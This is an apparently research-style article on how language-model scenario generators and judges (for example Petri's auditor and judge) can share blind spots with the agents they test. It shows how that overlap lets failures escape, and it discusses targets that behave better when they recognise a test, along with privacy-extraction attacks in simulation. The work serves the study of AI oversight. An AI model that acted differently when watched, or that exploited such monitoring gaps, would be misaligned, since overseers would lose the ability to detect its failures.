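# Measuring blind-spot overlap between scenario generators and the agents they test

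## What is being measured, and why shared origin matters

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans, calls software tools and acts on someone's behalf. Developers test agents in simulated situations before release, and they increasingly use a second language model, the *scenario generator* (or generator), to write those situations. The generator often plays the other characters too. The system it tests is the *agent under test*, which may be a single model or a population of interacting agents.

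Testing of this kind is fast and covers many situations, but it can only find failures in situations that the generator produces. This is a problem when the generator and agent belong to the same *family*, meaning that they share a developer, base weights or a training lineage. Whatever in their common training causes the agent to fail in some situation may also keep the generator from writing that situation. The developer then gets a clean test report and wrongly concludes that the agent doesn't have that failure. The size of this overlap is hard to measure because undiscovered failures can't be counted.

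Family membership comes in degrees. Two sizes of model from the same release share nearly everything, while two models that one developer trained years apart may share much less. Models from rival developers also learn from much of the same public text, so even models from different families are partly related.

### An audit in Petri

Petri is an open-source tool for automated tests of this sort. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released it in October 2025 and has since handed it to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit. Anthropic reports that Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the UK's AI Security Institute relies on it heavily when testing whether models would sabotage AI research.

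Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes three roles. An *auditor* model builds and steers a scenario, a *target* model acts in it, and a *judge* model scores the finished transcript. The auditor starts from a seed, a short instruction in plain language. One seed has the auditor play a user who is near the start of a manic episode and doesn't recognise the condition, to find out whether the target will support the user's destructive plans. The auditor might give the target an ordinary system message and then write, as the user, that he hasn't slept for two days and wants to empty his savings and drive to Nevada tonight. After each reply from the target, the auditor answers or invents the results of any tools the target called, until it ends the exchange or reaches the turn limit.

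The auditor can also roll the conversation back. For example, if the target urges caution about Nevada, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try a softer version, such as a spontaneous road trip with no mention of savings. Only the auditor remembers the abandoned branch. At the end, the judge scores each behaviour on a list from 1 to 10 and justifies each score in writing. It also scores the audit itself, for example on whether the auditor ran a valid scenario. That check is useful, but it can't detect scenarios the auditor never wrote, because the judge only scores existing transcripts.

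In Petri, the auditor is the generator and the target is the agent under test. Users choose the model for each role. The sample command in Petri's original *Tutorial* uses Claude Sonnet 4 as auditor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet as target and Claude Opus 4 as judge, all made by Anthropic. The command shouldn't be read as a recommendation, but a newcomer who pastes it runs a same-family test without having chosen to. The sample command in the current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, pairs a Claude auditor and a Claude judge with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as target.

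Anthropic took more care in its published comparisons. The pilot in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) tested 14 targets on 111 seeds. Five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each served as auditor and as judge, to dilute the biases of any one model. The follow-up, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), used two auditors from two developers, three judges from three developers and 181 seeds. Mixing auditors is a sensible precaution against shared blind spots, but it doesn't measure them, because the results are average scores. Even the pilot's breakdown by auditor gives only mean scores over all the seeds, which don't show which failures one auditor found and another missed.

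People still do part of the generator's job in Petri. Anthropic found that current models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch and better at varying a seed that a person has written. The auditor's blind spots therefore matter only within the range of scenarios that the seeds cover. That protection shrinks as models take over writing the seeds too.

### Simulations with several agents

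Language models already write scenarios for simulations in which agents meet one another, and the families overlap in various ways.

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turned a public catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 two-player dilemmas, such as two rival states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 selected the entries that involve strategic interaction from the catalogue's 1,612 and chose which of six classic games fit each one. It then wrote a scenario for each of the 1,816 resulting pairs of risk and game, and graded the scenarios, which removed 281. GPT-5.1 was also one of the 15 models tested, along with other OpenAI models and models from the Claude, Gemini, Grok, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

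GPT-5.1 reached the socially best outcome in 64% of cases, close to the 61% average for all 15 models. This might suggest that it did not make the test easy for itself, at least on the dilemmas in the benchmark. However, GPT-5.1 also classed 1,008 catalogue entries as not strategic. If it overlooked a conflict of interest in one of them that it would also overlook as a player, that dilemma never entered the benchmark and could not affect its score. Two human annotators checked a sample of 30 retained scenarios and agreed on the type of game in 26, which is evidence about the quality of the scenarios GPT-5.1 kept but not about what it left out. The interaction is also limited, since each model chooses only once, mostly against a copy of itself, and as an adviser to the player.

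*Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (Zhang and Yang, 2025) simulates three agents interacting over many turns. One is the subject of the private information, a second holds it, and a third tries to extract it through mock versions of applications such as Gmail. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, with manual curation, produced 100 test configurations from privacy norms in earlier work, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini played all three agents. Models from the same developer therefore helped write the situations and acted in them, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the messages for leaks.

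In a later phase, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro became the generator and repeatedly rewrote the attacking agent's instructions, using transcripts of earlier attempts. Zhang and Yang had picked five scenarios in which little leaked under the basic instructions. The search raised the average "leak velocity" in these scenarios, a score that rises as more private items leak and as they leak sooner, from 3.4% to 76.0%. The gain may not come from using a generator from an outside model family, because the switch from fixed instructions to repeated search happened at the same time and could alone account for all of it.

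*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which buyers' agents search for, question and pay sellers' agents. The generator, a language model, only puts the customers' requests and the business descriptions into words, while a sampling procedure sets the orders, prices and amenities. The agents ran on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Qwen family. The researchers themselves decided what to probe, and one of their probes exposed a failure in every model they tried. Buyers' agents took the first proposal to arrive in 60 to 100% of cases and almost never took the third.

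Automation has gone further in tests of single agents. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) is a fully automated framework for generating scenarios, and its evaluation tested 12 agents on 2,144 episodes each. Claude Opus 4.7 did the quality checking, and two of the 12 agents were Claude models. Discarding scenarios because they look implausible narrows the test as much as never writing them, so "generator" has to cover everything that writes, filters or steers the scenarios.

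### Catch rate, recall and reach

A *failure type* is a class of failures that a study counts as one, such as "accepts the first offer without comparing". A *tester* is a generator or a group of people that looks for failures.

The *catch rate* is the probability that a given tester finds a given failure type in one test run of fixed size. It depends on both the tester and the agent. Zhang and Yang took attack instructions that had scored 76.0% against GPT-4.1-mini and tried them on other models. The score fell to 52.2% against GPT-4.1 and 39.4% against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

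*Recall* is the share of a stated set of failure types that a tester finds within a stated budget. Let $p_i$ be the catch rate for type $i$, and suppose that runs are independent. A type escapes $n$ runs with probability $(1-p_i)^n$, so the expected recall over $N$ types is

$$R_n=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right].$$

*Reach* is the share of failure types with a catch rate above zero. It is the ceiling that recall, $R_n$, approaches as the budget $n$ grows. Unlike recall, reach can be reported without a budget.

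A tester's *blind spot* is the set of failure types that it either cannot catch or catches so rarely that it would not find them in any realistic number of runs. The definition includes the rarely caught types because, in practice, a very small catch rate is hard to distinguish from zero. A hundred runs without a catch rule out only catch rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. A failure type with a catch rate of one in a thousand would go uncaught in all hundred runs about 90% of the time.

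The *origin effect* is the part of a generator's missed failures caused by its sharing a family with the agent, rather than by the generator's weakness or small budget.

### Four reasons why a failure goes unfound

**Too few runs** can leave a situation untested even though the generator is able to produce it. When Zhang and Yang put the more careful GPT-4.1 in the defender's role, no attack succeeded in the first steps of the search, but the search had found substantial leaks by the end. A tester with fewer runs available could have stopped early and reported that the agent was safe. In Petri's pilot, each auditor ran each seed once per target, which is reasonable for a broad survey but gives little information about rare failures.

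A weak generator cannot produce some situations, whichever agent it is testing. In Petri's pilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro as auditor confused its role with the target's about 10% of the time and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30% of transcripts. Scenarios can also fail to tempt the target. For Petri 2.0, the developers made temptations less conspicuous so that targets would be less likely to suspect a test, but Anthropic found that some targets then did not respond to them.

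A target that recognises a test may behave better, and auditors' prose gives them away. Anthropic found the word "curious" 233 times as often in auditors' messages as in human chat. This is mostly because auditors are weak at imitating people. But a target might recognise prose from its own model family more readily than prose from others, in which case shared origin would explain some of the apparent weakness. The word count can't show whether this happens, because it compares auditors with humans and not one model family with another.

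The agent may fail in a generated situation, but the judge doesn't recognise the failure and passes the transcript, perhaps because the judge and the agent belong to the same model family. In the final count, this looks the same as if the generator had never produced the situation.

Suppose the buyer's agent accepts the first offer because its training taught it to treat an acceptable offer as the natural end of a negotiation. A generator with the same training may write sellers who each make one decent offer, and may never write one who makes a better offer later. If such a scenario comes up anyway, the generator may filter it out as odd. And if the agent does accept a poor early offer, an auditor from the same model family may find the choice reasonable and test something else, where another auditor would have rolled back the conversation and probed further.

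*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists identical blind spots as one way that interacting agents fail, because they create a false consensus while every component seems to work normally. If every agent in the market comes from one model family, they may all let the same mistake pass, and a generator from that family may not produce a scenario that exposes it. Whether models of one family repeat each other's mistakes to this extent has to be tested.

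The aim is to measure the effect of shared origin alone, which requires knowing which scenarios an equally able generator of a different origin would have reached. Nobody can change Claude Sonnet 4's ancestry while holding its ability fixed, so researchers have to substitute another real model. That model also differs in ability, in how well the prompt suits it, and in many other ways.

Petri's pilot provides only weak evidence that shared origin matters. GPT-5 seemed better than the other auditors at auditing Claude Sonnet models, which is what an origin effect would produce, but Anthropic would not rank any auditor above the others with confidence. Under an earlier version of the auditor's prompt, o4-mini had elicited far more misbehaviour than the other auditors, so GPT-5's lead may reflect the prompt's wording rather than the auditor's origin.

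Zhang and Yang's results also mix the effects of ability and origin. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the writer of attacks, both GPT-4.1, from the same developer as the agents, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same developer as Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse. Ability is enough to explain both results.

The definition allows the origin effect to be negative, and for some agents it could be. A generator that resembles the agent may be good at anticipating its failures, and so may find some that an unrelated generator would miss.

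### An invented marketplace

An example with known answers helps show what a test can and cannot reveal. Its numbers are all invented, and the counts of finds are expected values (averages over many imagined repetitions).

In a simulated marketplace, every buyer and seller is an agent from family A. These agents have exactly 200 failure types. Three testers look for them: generator A, from the same family; generator B, from another family; and a team of people. The judge makes no mistakes. The testers' catch rates are as follows.

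| | Generator A | Generator B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on 120 types | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Catch rate on 50 further types | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Catch rate on the last 30 types | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Expected finds in one run | 60 | 70 | 40 |
| Recall in one run | 30% | 35% | 20% |
| Reach | 60% | 85% | 100% |

Of B's 70 finds, 60 are types that A can also catch, and 10 are from the 50 types that A cannot. In one run, A and B each catch half of the same 120 types. If their catches are independent, they are expected to have a quarter of those types, or 30 finds, in common.

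In the example, B is assumed to be the counterfactual for A. It is as able as A, since it catches the 120 common types at the same rate, and it differs only in origin. The origin effect on A's reach is therefore the 50 types that B can catch and A cannot, or 25 percentage points. Neither generator can catch the last 30 types, so those count as weakness. Of the 140 types that A is expected to miss in its first run, 60 are due to the small budget, 30 to weakness and 50 to shared origin.

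But a developer who compared one run of A with one run of B would see recall of 30% against 35%. The 25-point effect would appear as a 5-point difference, because B catches the extra types only one time in five. The difference grows with more runs. Expected recall is 58% for A and 75% for B after five runs each, and 60% and 82% after ten. The people have the lowest recall after one run, but overtake A at the fourth and B at the eighth.

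In real testing, catch rates vary from type to type, A would find some failures that B misses, and people have blind spots of their own. A real developer also doesn't know that there are 200 types. With generator A alone, the expected number of distinct failures rises from 60 after one run to 119 after seven, then levels off at 120. The curve would look the same if the marketplace had only 120 failure types and A had found them all.

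## Deciding what counts as a failure, and when two failures are the same

The invented marketplace had 200 failure types by assumption. A real developer starts with transcripts and has to decide which of them contain a failure and which failures are the same. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) treats these decisions as two functions. One takes an agent's output and returns 1 if it contains a failure. The other compares a failed output with the failures already on record and returns 1 if the failure is new. Li, Hays and colleagues use these functions to bound the probability that the next session produces a new kind of failure, and they point out that the bound is only as useful as the two definitions behind it. Any figure for the overlap between two generators has the same limitation.

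### What to count

Suppose a generator writes 40 prompts that tempt a buyer's agent to take the first offer, and the developer runs each one five times. The agent fails at least once on every prompt, and in 150 of the 200 transcripts. Depending on the unit, the generator has found 40 failing prompts, 150 failing transcripts or one behaviour. Counting prompts or transcripts favours a generator that repeats itself. Different behaviours can also share a root cause. If the agent takes first offers because it learned in training to end conversations early, it may skip the returns policy for the same reason.

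An agent's failure can have a cause outside the model. Users of the transcript-analysis system in *Taxi* (2026) found near-identical authentication failures across many unrelated runs and traced them all to one revoked credential. In another case, a search tool silently mishandled valid search patterns and reported no matches, and the agent relied on that result. A study of a model's blind spots might reasonably exclude both cases, but it should adopt that rule before counting failures.

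Automatic checks can also count one failure several times. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between agents that operate computers, applies several checks to each task. For 12 of the 15 models, failed checks clustered, and a run tended to pass every check or fail at least four. This suggests that the agents misunderstood whole tasks. If so, a tally of failed checks would count one misunderstanding at least four times.

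The denominator of a failure rate also needs a defined unit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 responses, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate the failure rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is closer to what a user experiences. Kaur also argues that a tester who sends a hundred messages, each written in reaction to the last reply, has run one trial. By that rule, a Petri audit is one trial, however many turns and rollbacks it contains.

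In a population of agents, some failures are failures of the interaction rather than of any single agent. For example, two sellers' agents might each match the lowest price on the market and never go below it. This rule is sensible for one seller, but when both follow it, they stop competing on price. Counting failures by agent would give zero, or perhaps two, and a judge who read only one agent's messages would see nothing wrong.

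The simplest rule is to treat the whole simulation as the trial, count each failure type at most once per simulation, and record which agents took part. If ten buyers' agents take the first offer in the same market, they are not ten independent observations of that failure, because they all met the same sellers. Li and colleagues leave swarms of interacting agents to future work because their statistics would first need a model of how the agents depend on one another.

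### Two measures of overlap

*Jaccard similarity* is the number of failure types that both testers found, divided by the number that at least one of them found. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of finds,

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

In one run of the marketplace example, generator A finds 60 failure types and generator B finds 70, including 30 that both find. Together they find 60 + 70 − 30 = 100 distinct types, so their Jaccard similarity is 30/100, or 30%.

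The *φ correlation* also takes account of what both testers missed. Write each tester's results as a vector with a 1 for every type it found and a 0 for every type it missed. Let $n_{11}$ be the number of types that both found, $n_{10}$ those that only A found, $n_{01}$ those that only B found, and $n_{00}$ those that neither found. Then

$$\phi=\frac{n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}.$$

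φ is 1 when the vectors are identical and 0 when the finds coincide only as often as chance predicts. It takes shared misses into account, which is an advantage in a study of blind spots, but a developer doesn't know the number of shared misses, $n_{00}$. With all 200 types on the list, φ is 0.21. If there were only 140 types, the same finds would give 0. A developer who lists only the 100 types that somebody found sets $n_{00}$ to zero and gets −0.53. φ is therefore safe to use on a list of failures drawn up without either tester, but misleading on the testers' pooled finds.

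Researchers who study usability testing, in which evaluators watch people use a product and note the problems, reached a similar conclusion. MeasuringU's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* explains why they avoid reporting the share of all known problems that each evaluator found. The list of known problems consists of the evaluators' own finds, so a lone evaluator always scores 100% and two can't average below 50%. The usual measure is "any-2 agreement", the Jaccard similarity averaged over every pair of evaluators.

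Jaccard similarity can mislead because it depends on the budget. In the marketplace, two separate runs of generator A would each find 60 types and share 30, for a similarity of 33%. A overlaps with itself barely more than it overlaps with B, although its blind spot is the same in both runs. With unlimited runs, A would find 120 types and B would find 170, including all of A's, for a similarity of 71%. A low similarity after one run is therefore not evidence that two generators have different blind spots. The developer has to compare it with the overlap between repeated runs of one generator.

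*TRUE* (2026) reran one procedure for discovering failure modes on subsamples of its data, which covered reasoning problems rather than agents. The resulting sets of failure modes had Jaccard similarities of 0.59 and above. Two different generators with a similarity of 0.59 on such a task would agree as closely as some runs of a single procedure.

### How similar is the same?

If the failures found in the marketplace are now sorted into broad kinds, such as "accepts a bad offer" or "reveals its budget", A's 60 types might cover 15 kinds and B's 70 might cover 16, with 14 in common. That makes 17 distinct kinds and a Jaccard similarity of 82%, although the generators and transcripts have not changed. A rule that treats every transcript as unique would give 0%, and a rule with the single category "the agent failed" would give 100%.

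Broad failure categories hide blind spots because a generator gets credit for a whole category after finding one failure in it. For example, a generator that has only written sellers who make a single offer can expose "accepts a bad offer", and nobody will notice that it never wrote a seller who improves the offer later. Very narrow categories have the opposite problem, because two generators that found the same weakness with slightly different wording appear to have found different failures.

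Li and colleagues describe several rules for deciding when two failures are the same. A developer can set a list of categories in advance, group failures by the similarity of their descriptions, or call a failure new if existing fixes would not have prevented it. The last rule suits a developer best because it ties the count to work someone has to do, but it requires a judgement about fixes that may not exist yet. For their experiment on coding agents, Li and colleagues had a model describe the failures and then clustered the descriptions. This produced 538 categories from at most 1,033 failed sessions, an average of fewer than two sessions per category. With categories this narrow, two testers could easily have few in common by chance.

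A clustering program that links similar pairs of failures may group two that have little in common because both resemble a third. *ProbeAgent* (2026) guards against this by checking the similarity of the whole group and splitting it if necessary. Even then, a new failure may fit several of *ProbeAgent*'s descriptions or none, and researchers have to decide how to count such cases when measuring overlap.

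The similarity threshold can change how many distinct failures a method is credited with without changing how methods rank. *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (2026) compared seven methods for generating test inputs automatically, at three thresholds. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 increased one method's count of distinct failures from 5,910 to 6,590, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same. However, the procedure never merged failures with different outputs, which limited the threshold's effect. The counts also don't show how much the failures found by different methods overlapped.

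People also disagree about which problems are the same. Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novice evaluators run usability tests and then match one another's problems, individually and in teams, while ten experts matched the same problems independently. Overall agreement was about 40%. Individuals, teams and experts produced evaluator effects of similar size, but they disagreed fundamentally about which problems matched. In *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions* (2008), the same researchers gave 52 novices one set of descriptions and four matching techniques. The techniques produced different numbers of unique problems and different groupings. Agent failures may be easier to match than usability problems, because transcripts record exactly what happened. Even so, two similar overlap figures may be based on quite different matchings.

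### When the judge misses failures

The example so far assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. If the judge instead can't recognise half of all failure types, and misses half of those found only by A, half of those found only by B and half of those found by both, then A's finds drop to 30 and B's to 35, with 15 shared. That leaves 50 distinct types and a Jaccard similarity of 30%, the same as before. Because the numerator and denominator have both halved, the overlap can't be used to detect that half the failures are missing.

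A judge from A's family could perform worse. In one run, B finds ten failure types that A can never catch. If the judge can't recognise those ten either, the developer sees the results in the last row of this table.

| Judge | A's finds | B's finds | Shared | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises every failure | 60 | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| Misses half of all types, evenly | 30 | 35 | 15 | 30% |
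| Misses the types that A can't catch | 60 | 60 | 30 | 33% |

In that row, B is indistinguishable from a second run of A. The judge has hidden the whole effect of shared origin, so the developer would conclude that a generator from another family adds nothing. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes how this can happen with clinical text: a judge and a writer from the same family may share gaps in knowledge, so the judge gives high marks to errors that neither can identify.

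Judges miss many failures. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, compared a commercially deployed food-ordering agent's automatic quality gate with a full human reading of the transcripts. In one batch, the gate caught two of nine recurring problems. In another, it passed all 100 conversations, although people had confirmed 23 defects in them.

This happened partly because the language-model judge's rubric had no category for faults in the order confirmation or the cart. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge had written a note about a suspected bug in 125. Most of those notes described such faults, and the judge filed 113 of 114 under "brand voice". The gate didn't use the rubric scores anyway. The rates come from one company's system and don't generalize, but the case shows that a judge can record a failure that the final count omits.

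A better model doesn't necessarily solve this, because the judge also needs the right evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), the best judge without the source document reached a balanced accuracy of 0.587, where 0.5 is chance, while the worst judge with the document reached 0.775. In the marketplace, a judge would need to see the offers that the buyer's agent never looked at. But evidence isn't always enough. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could spot agents that wrongly appeared to have completed a task. On one benchmark, no judge scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is again chance, even with the full task specification.

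### Remedies and their limits

Programmatic checks avoid some of this. A program can compare the price the agent paid with the lowest price available, and a confident closing message won't affect the result. But the program checks only what somebody thought to specify, and if the generator writes both the scenarios and the checks, the same blind spot may affect both. Zhang and colleagues add that a check on the final state can't show where the agent's behaviour went wrong.

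Using a judge from another family is easy to try. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* documents a command that rescores saved Petri audits with a different judge. Because the transcripts stay fixed, any change in the scores comes from the judge and not from the generator. The guide also recommends using the same scoring rubric on both sides of a comparison.

A different origin doesn't make a judge good, however. *aipsy-judge* (2026) tried seven open models as judges of psychological safety, and six failed. Three of the six often couldn't produce the required format, and the other three caught between 0 and 2% of the safety failures. Judges from the same developer can also miss different errors. *C2-Faith* (2026) planted errors in chains of reasoning and tested three judges, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. All three judges caught the same 79.8% of the errors, but 40 errors were missed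 only by GPT-4.1 and four only by o4-mini.

Which transcripts the second judge reads matters as much as where the judge comes from. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, model a second judge that reviews only what the first has flagged. They calculate from assumed error rates that the share of flagged cases that are real failures rises from 14% to 57% if the two judges err independently, and does not change if they always err together. With independent errors, the second judge removes false alarms but also rejects some real failures, so the share of real failures still flagged falls from 90% to about 77% on the same assumptions. To recover failures that the first judge missed, the second has to read the transcripts that the first did not flag.

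Noumi and colleagues found that test software often records "no failure" for a run it can't score. They expect such runs to include a disproportionate number of severe failures, so an overlap study should report unscored runs separately.

Human audits can estimate how much the judge misses if the sample includes transcripts it passed. Li and colleagues require every true failure to have some chance of an audit, which replaces the judge's verdict with a label that they treat as the truth. In one of their experiments, random audits cut the average number of these labels from 3,045 to 896 but raised the number of sessions needed from 3,045 to 8,943. A language model supplied those labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well human auditors would do. People are imperfect judges too. *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, by Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, reports on four evaluators who analysed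 the same four videotaped sessions. Only 20% of the 93 problems were detected by all four, and 46% were detected by just one.

Developers should set the counting rules before they see the results, so that they can't choose the grain that makes a favoured generator look best. The people who match failures should also not know which generator found them. Neither precaution makes the chosen grain correct, so a study should report the overlap at several grains and include the list of matched failures. If a gap between same-family and cross-family testers appears at only one grain, it probably comes from how the failures were matched.

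### Comparing success rates across studies

Researchers often summarize adversarial tests with the *attack success rate*, the share of a tester's goals on which a judge decides that the system misbehaved. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that it is often unsound to compare generator A's rate from one study with generator B's rate from another. They require that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and that each rate be a valid measurement of its quantity.

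Their example of the first problem is a published comparison in which one method succeeded on 89% of goals and a rival on 31%. The first method had 392 attempts at each goal and needed only one success, while the second was scored on one response. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, 392 independent attempts succeed at least once with probability

$$1-(1-0.01)^{392}\approx 0.98.$$

The difference in counting could account for much of the gap. Researchers usually can't correct such a comparison unless the original study logged each attempt.

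Validity fails when the tests or the judge don't match the definition of a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues read ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities in one study and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in just one case. They also show how a judge can create a difference between equal systems. If a system's true failure rate is $\alpha$, the expected observed rate is

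$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real failures that the judge flags and FPR is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags wrongly. In their example, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Yet the expected observed rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge mostly misses failures in one system and mostly raises false alarms in the other. For a comparison of generators, researchers would need to measure the judge's errors separately on each generator's transcripts.

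### What a test without findings proves

Kaur argues that clean results are useful evidence, within limits. If an agent has no failures in 520 independent prompts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. That result shifts the odds towards a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by a factor of about 14, but towards 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. Prompts built from a few templates provide less evidence than the same number of independent prompts, because the agent tends to pass or fail them together.

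The bound also applies only to the kind of prompts in the test. If failures occur on prompts that the test almost never samples, a clean result puts no bound on how often they occur in use.

Kaur's general formula makes the connection with blind spots exact. Let $q_1$ be the probability that one trial exposes a failure if the agent is unsafe, and $q_0$ the probability that it reports one if the agent is acceptable. After $n$ independent trials without a finding, the odds that the agent is unsafe are multiplied by

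$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

With $q_1=0.9$ and $q_0=0.1$, a single clean trial divides the odds by nine. But if the generator can't produce the dangerous situation, and the judge raises no false alarms, $q_1$ and $q_0$ are both zero. The factor is then 1 for every $n$, so even ten thousand clean runs don't change the odds.

Kaur therefore wants testers to measure $q_1$ on a positive control, a reference model known to have the problem, and notes that almost no laboratory reports it. For a generator, the control would be an agent with a known failure. Catching that failure shows that the generator can reach it, but $q_1$ remains unknown for every other type of failure.

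## The probability theory of coincident misses

Suppose an agent fails in 20% of situations and a tester misses half of all situations. Multiplying the two rates gives 10% as the share of situations that end in an unnoticed failure, but this is correct only if the tester's misses are unrelated to the agent's failures. Engineers who met the same problem with backup equipment worked out the mathematics in the 1980s.

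Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains the idea with an emergency cooling system that has two identical pumps. If one pump fails to start, the other becomes more likely to fail, because the first failure is evidence that conditions are hard on pumps of that type. In the extreme case, conditions that stop every such pump occur one time in ten, and no pump fails otherwise. The second pump is then useless, because the system fails 10% of the time with one pump or two. If the pumps failed independently, a system with two would fail only 1% of the time.

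### Eckhardt and Lee's model

Software engineers hoped to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions of the same program. Eckhardt and Lee asked whether these versions would fail independently in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They imagined picking programs at random from all those that programmers might write to one specification. The difficulty of an input $x$, written $\theta(x)$, is the share of all these possible programs that fail on it.

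Take two programs picked independently. On a fixed input $x$, each fails with probability $\theta(x)$, and learning that one has failed tells you nothing about the other, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. In use, though, the input varies. Averaging over inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail})=E[\theta(X)^2]=E[\theta(X)]^2+\text{Var}[\theta(X)].$$

The first term on the right is the prediction under independence. The variance is positive unless all inputs that occur are equally difficult. So even if the teams never communicate, their programs will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

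Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. Both land tails with probability (0.16 + 0.36)/2 = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 expected if the two outcomes were independent.

The gap can be far larger. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five inputs, one of which makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. A randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058. If failures were independent, two such programs would fail together with probability 0.0000336, but the actual probability is 0.0037, about 110 times higher. Because failures are confined to a few rare inputs, one program's failure is strong evidence that the input is a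 hard one. Good average performance by both programs is therefore no evidence that they fail independently.

In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson found that, as the model predicts, separately written programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus found the same in experiments with coding agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026).

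### From two programs to an agent and its tester

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, adapts the model to a builder that writes software and a verifier that checks it. The same algebra applies to an agent and its tester. Let $b(x)$ be the probability that the agent fails in situation $x$, and $t(x)$ the probability that the tester misses the failure if there is one. If the two are independent once the situation is fixed, a failure occurs and escapes with probability $b(x)t(x)$. Averaging over the situations that the agent will meet in use gives the escape probability:

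$$P_{\text{esc}}=E[b(X)\,t(X)]=E[b(X)]\,E[t(X)]+\text{Cov}(b(X),t(X)).$$

The last step only uses the definition of covariance, which is the average of a product minus the product of the averages.

Suppose that in half of the simulated markets each seller makes a single offer, and in the other half a better offer arrives later. The invented rates below produce the averages given at the start of this section.

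| | Single-offer markets | Markets with a later offer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent fails | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Tester misses a failure | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Failure occurs and escapes | 1% | 27% | 14% |

If the tester's misses were independent of the agent's failures, 10% of cases would escape. The other four percentage points are the covariance, which is positive because the tester is weakest in the markets where the agent fails most.

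A short argument shows why the covariance tends to be positive. Assume that situations differ in some underlying difficulty, and that neither $b$ nor $t$ ever falls as difficulty rises. Pick two situations, $X$ and $X'$, at random. The harder one has at least as high a value of $b$ and at least as high a value of $t$, so

$$\big(b(X)-b(X')\big)\big(t(X)-t(X')\big)\ge 0.$$

The average of the left-hand side is $2\,\text{Cov}(b,t)$, so the covariance can't be negative. This argument doesn't require the agent and the tester to have anything in common. Models from rival developers could both do badly in long negotiations simply because long negotiations are hard.

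Ghanem argues that a common origin adds to this effect, because a model tends to treat the flaws it produces as normal and so tends not to flag them. That reasoning fits a code reviewer, which is shown the flawed code, better than a generator, which has to write the situation in which the flaw appears. To share the agent's blind spot, the generator would have to find that situation unnatural or uninteresting. If resembling the agent instead helps the generator anticipate the agent's failures, shared origin lowers the covariance.

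For a generator, $t(x)$ also falls as the number of runs grows, so any figure for the covariance belongs to a particular budget.

### Methods that differ on purpose

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both programs come from the same pool, so an input that is hard for one team is equally hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use deliberately different methods. Each input then has two difficulties, $\theta_A(x)$ and $\theta_B(x)$, and the variance in the earlier formula becomes a covariance:

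$$P(\text{both fail})=E[\theta_A(X)]\,E[\theta_B(X)]+\text{Cov}(\theta_A(X),\theta_B(X)).$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B and vice versa, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini doubted that anyone could justify assuming this in a real software project.

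It is more plausible for fault-finding methods, which are closer to testing agents. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied the mathematics to several methods inspecting a single program. In the paper, $\theta_A(i)$ is the probability that method A misses fault $i$, or one minus its catch rate for that fault.

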